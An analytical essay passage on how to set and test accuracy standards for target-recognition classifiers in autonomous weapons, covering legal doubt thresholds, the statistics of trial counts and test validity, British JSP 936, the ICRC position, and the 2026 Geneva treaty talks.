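No identification is completely certain, so if any doubt barred an attack, every attack would be unlawful. The rule must therefore tolerate some doubt, as Britain acknowledges by using the word "substantial". The dispute is over whether anyone can set a numerical limit in advance.

Programming a weapon to select targets makes it hard to avoid deciding how much error is acceptable. If a weapon attacks every object that scores above 0.80, and its scores are calibrated, somebody has accepted almost a one-in-five chance of error for objects just above the threshold. If lawyers don't choose the threshold, engineers will, so it seems better for the people responsible for legal compliance to know the figure and approve it.

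Courts have not used a numerical threshold. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, given the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person was a combatant. That information can include facts that no image score reflects, such as that families use a certain road every Friday.

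A fixed threshold also does not account for whether more information can be gathered before an attack. Suppose two trucks each have a 95% chance of being military. An observer can watch the first for another hour at no risk, while the second seems about to fire on a village. Attacking the first truck now would probably breach the duty to verify, but attacking the second might be lawful.

The probability also depends on which cases one counts. Perhaps 95% of all trucks with a certain outline are military, and 60% of those parked at a market. Both figures can be correct, but only the second uses everything the attacker knows.

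These objections show that a high confidence score cannot prove an attack lawful, but they are much weaker against requiring a minimum score. A commander could rule out attacks based on labels scored below 0.95 and still require further checks above that. The earlier calculation based on the harm from errors can help to choose the minimum. An exception for imminent threats would be the hardest part of the rule to write, because it would have covered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who believed that a missile was coming straight at them.

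### A human standard or a stricter one

One way to choose a figure is to require that a machine make no more mistakes than the people it replaces. The argument for this is that a stricter limit can lead to more mistakes. If soldiers misidentify 4% of their targets and a machine misidentifies 2%, the soldiers would make 40 mistakes in 1,000 attacks and the machine would make 20. A maximum error rate of 1% would keep the machine out of use, and the soldiers would still make 40 mistakes.

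If the machine also makes attacks easier to carry out, a lower error rate can still produce more mistakes. With 5,000 attacks at an error rate of 2%, it would make 100 mistakes, more than the soldiers did. To keep the total at 40, its error rate would have to be 0.8%. Supporters of the human standard can reply that the extra attacks also hit more lawful targets and might shorten the war, but that is a strategic claim that a better classifier doesn't establish.

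Another reason for strictness is that copies of a program share their mistakes, while soldiers vary in what they overlook. If a classifier mistakes one model of water truck for a missile launcher, it will do so in every drone that carries it. In a district that uses those trucks, drones could repeatedly strike civilian vehicles even if the classifier's average error rate is low.

Applying the human standard also requires a measure of human performance on the same task. The published comparison for Maven, for example, has no figure for analysts in bad weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a 2% error rate is better than a 4% one, at the usual significance level, testers would also need about 1,100 independent cases for the people and as many for the machine. They could use fewer if they showed both the same images.

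Matching human performance under the same conditions seems a sensible minimum. The case for a stricter standard is strongest where software greatly increases the number of attacks, or where nobody can intervene after a wrong label.

### How many trials a requirement implies

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate p. The chance that it gets one trial right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent trials right is

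(1 − p)^n

Testers usually want to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the permitted maximum. They therefore look for the number of trials at which a system with exactly that error rate would have only a 5% chance of making no mistake:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This gives

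n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A test that allows a few errors needs more trials to establish the same bound.

| Maximum error rate | Trials needed with no error | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

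If the limit is a 1% error rate, a system that only just meets it will usually fail a test that requires 300 trials without an error. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. Developers therefore need a system far better than the requirement, or a larger test that allows some errors.

Repeating a test until the system passes defeats the test's purpose. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. If the developer runs ten such tests with new images each time and reports only the best, the chance of reporting a clean result rises to about 40%. Reusing the same images is worse, because engineers can correct the specific mistakes they have seen.

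The trials must also include cases in which the error could happen. A test on 3,000 tanks, all correctly labelled, measures how often the classifier misses a tank, but not how often it labels an ambulance as one. To put an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, testers need 3,000 non-targets.

A requirement on precision can be much more demanding. Suppose 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, the classifier finds 90% of the targets, and the buyer wants 99% of its target labels to be right. Among 10,000 vehicles, the classifier finds 90 targets, so it must raise fewer than one false alarm among the 9,900 non-targets. The permitted false alarm rate is about 1 in 11,000, and to support it, testers would need to run the classifier on about 33,000 non-targets without a false alarm.

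### Why the result holds only for conditions like those tested

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the weapon will meet in use. If all 300 trials took place in clear weather, they put no limit on the error rate in snow. If 20% of the weapon's attacks then take place in snow, the overall error rate could be as high as 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 100%, or 20.8%. This upper limit assumes that the classifier fails every time in snow, which is unlikely, but the clear-weather test cannot rule it out.

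Testing each of 20 combinations of terrain and weather separately would take 6,000 trials, and each conclusion would still have a 5% risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 20 are correct, testers would need about 600 trials for each combination, or 12,000 in all.

An opponent who adapts creates a more basic problem, because a random sample of last year's vehicles doesn't represent next year's. The directive requires tests against realistic countermeasures. These can show how the classifier performs against countermeasures the testers thought of, but they don't make the 3/n limit valid for any others. A million simulated trials are easy to run, but if the simulation omits something that confuses the classifier, none of them will reveal it.

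The trials must be independent of each other too, and thirty photographs of one truck are not, because they share its paint, its equipment and perhaps its background. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials to which such a sample corresponds with the formula

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of images per vehicle and r is the correlation between results for the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies it to 300 images of 10 vehicles, all labelled correctly.

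| Correlation | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test without errors gives no way to estimate the correlation, since every result is the same. The cautious solution is to count vehicles instead of images. Claiming a 1% error rate then requires about 300 different vehicles, which should not all come from one army depot.

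Few militaries can obtain 300 examples of an opponent's rocket launcher for testing, but civilian vehicles are easier to find. A strict limit on false alarms may therefore be more practical to test than an equally strict limit on missed targets. Mistaking civilian vehicles for targets is also the error that endangers civilians.

### British policy and the Red Cross position

Britain's rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice ethical principles from 2022, including reliability, which requires AI systems to perform within "acceptable performance parameters". The people responsible must review these parameters regularly, particularly when a system enters a new setting. Like the American directive, JSP 936 uses "acceptable" as its standard and sets no general accuracy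 figure.

JSP 936 covers more kinds of software than the American directive. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including programs that draw up target lists but are not weapons. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of their AI.

The ICRC would instead limit where and how armies can use autonomous weapons. It wants states to prohibit those that directly target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For the rest, it has proposed limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, restricting use where civilians are present, and requiring human supervision.

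Under these rules, an autonomous weapon that targets people would be unlawful even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The ICRC objects to such weapons partly because it believes a machine should not decide to kill a person, and greater accuracy would not remove that objection. Critics can argue that the ban might exclude a weapon that makes fewer errors than soldiers do.

Limits on place and time can also make an accuracy requirement easier to meet. A weapon that may attack only warships in a closed area of sea encounters few civilian objects, and testers can list most of the kinds of object it might detect. They would need far more evidence to show that the same classifier met the requirement on a city street.

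### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026, its group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. They left open whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

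The parties then held a review conference from 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

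Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that the experts should develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate such a treaty. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

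None of the reports on the conference mentions an accuracy requirement, and participants disagreed over whether rules should be binding at all. Even a binding instrument might use words such as "reliable" and "predictable" without defining them. Until at least 2028, the standard for target recognition will depend on existing law and on what each military demands from its suppliers.

### For and against a fixed numerical standard

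The convention already sets numerical standards for mines. Its 1996 protocol requires certain anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves. No more than 1 in 10 may fail to do so within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. States agreed on these figures even though they could not agree on every use of mines. Manufacturers can test mines against these limits by laying them in different soils and waiting for the set periods.

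A similar limit for target recognition would give suppliers a test they could fail, such as no more than 1 false alarm in 1,000, whereas almost any result can pass as "sufficient". Lavender's threshold was reportedly lowered when commanders wanted more targets, and a fixed figure would be harder to relax quietly. Officials from different countries could also compare weapons without first agreeing on what "appropriate" means.

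A classifier's error rate depends heavily on what passes in front of the sensor, whereas the failure rate of a mine's self-destruct mechanism depends mostly on how the manufacturer built it. The classifier in the earlier highway example would have met a standard of "95% accuracy", although most of its tank labels were wrong.

If the rule requires 99% accuracy but doesn't specify the test images, a supplier also has a strong incentive to choose images of familiar vehicles in clear weather. Once the weapon has passed, a commander may treat the certificate as permission to stop verifying targets, even though the duty to verify applies to each attack.

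Setting a numerical limit also doesn't ensure that the military will meet it. In 2008, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, it still didn't have enough munitions that met this limit, and it dropped the deadline.

Most of these objections apply to a bare accuracy figure and have less force against a limit that specifies the type of error, the conditions and the evidence. A military could, for example, require a test on vehicles the developers had never seen to show, with 95% confidence, that a classifier labels no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets in each kind of terrain and weather where it will be used. For five combinations of terrain and weather, the test would need at least 15,000 different vehicles, even if the classifier made no errors. If testers could collect enough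 vehicles only for clear weather in open country, the weapon's approval would have to be limited to those conditions.
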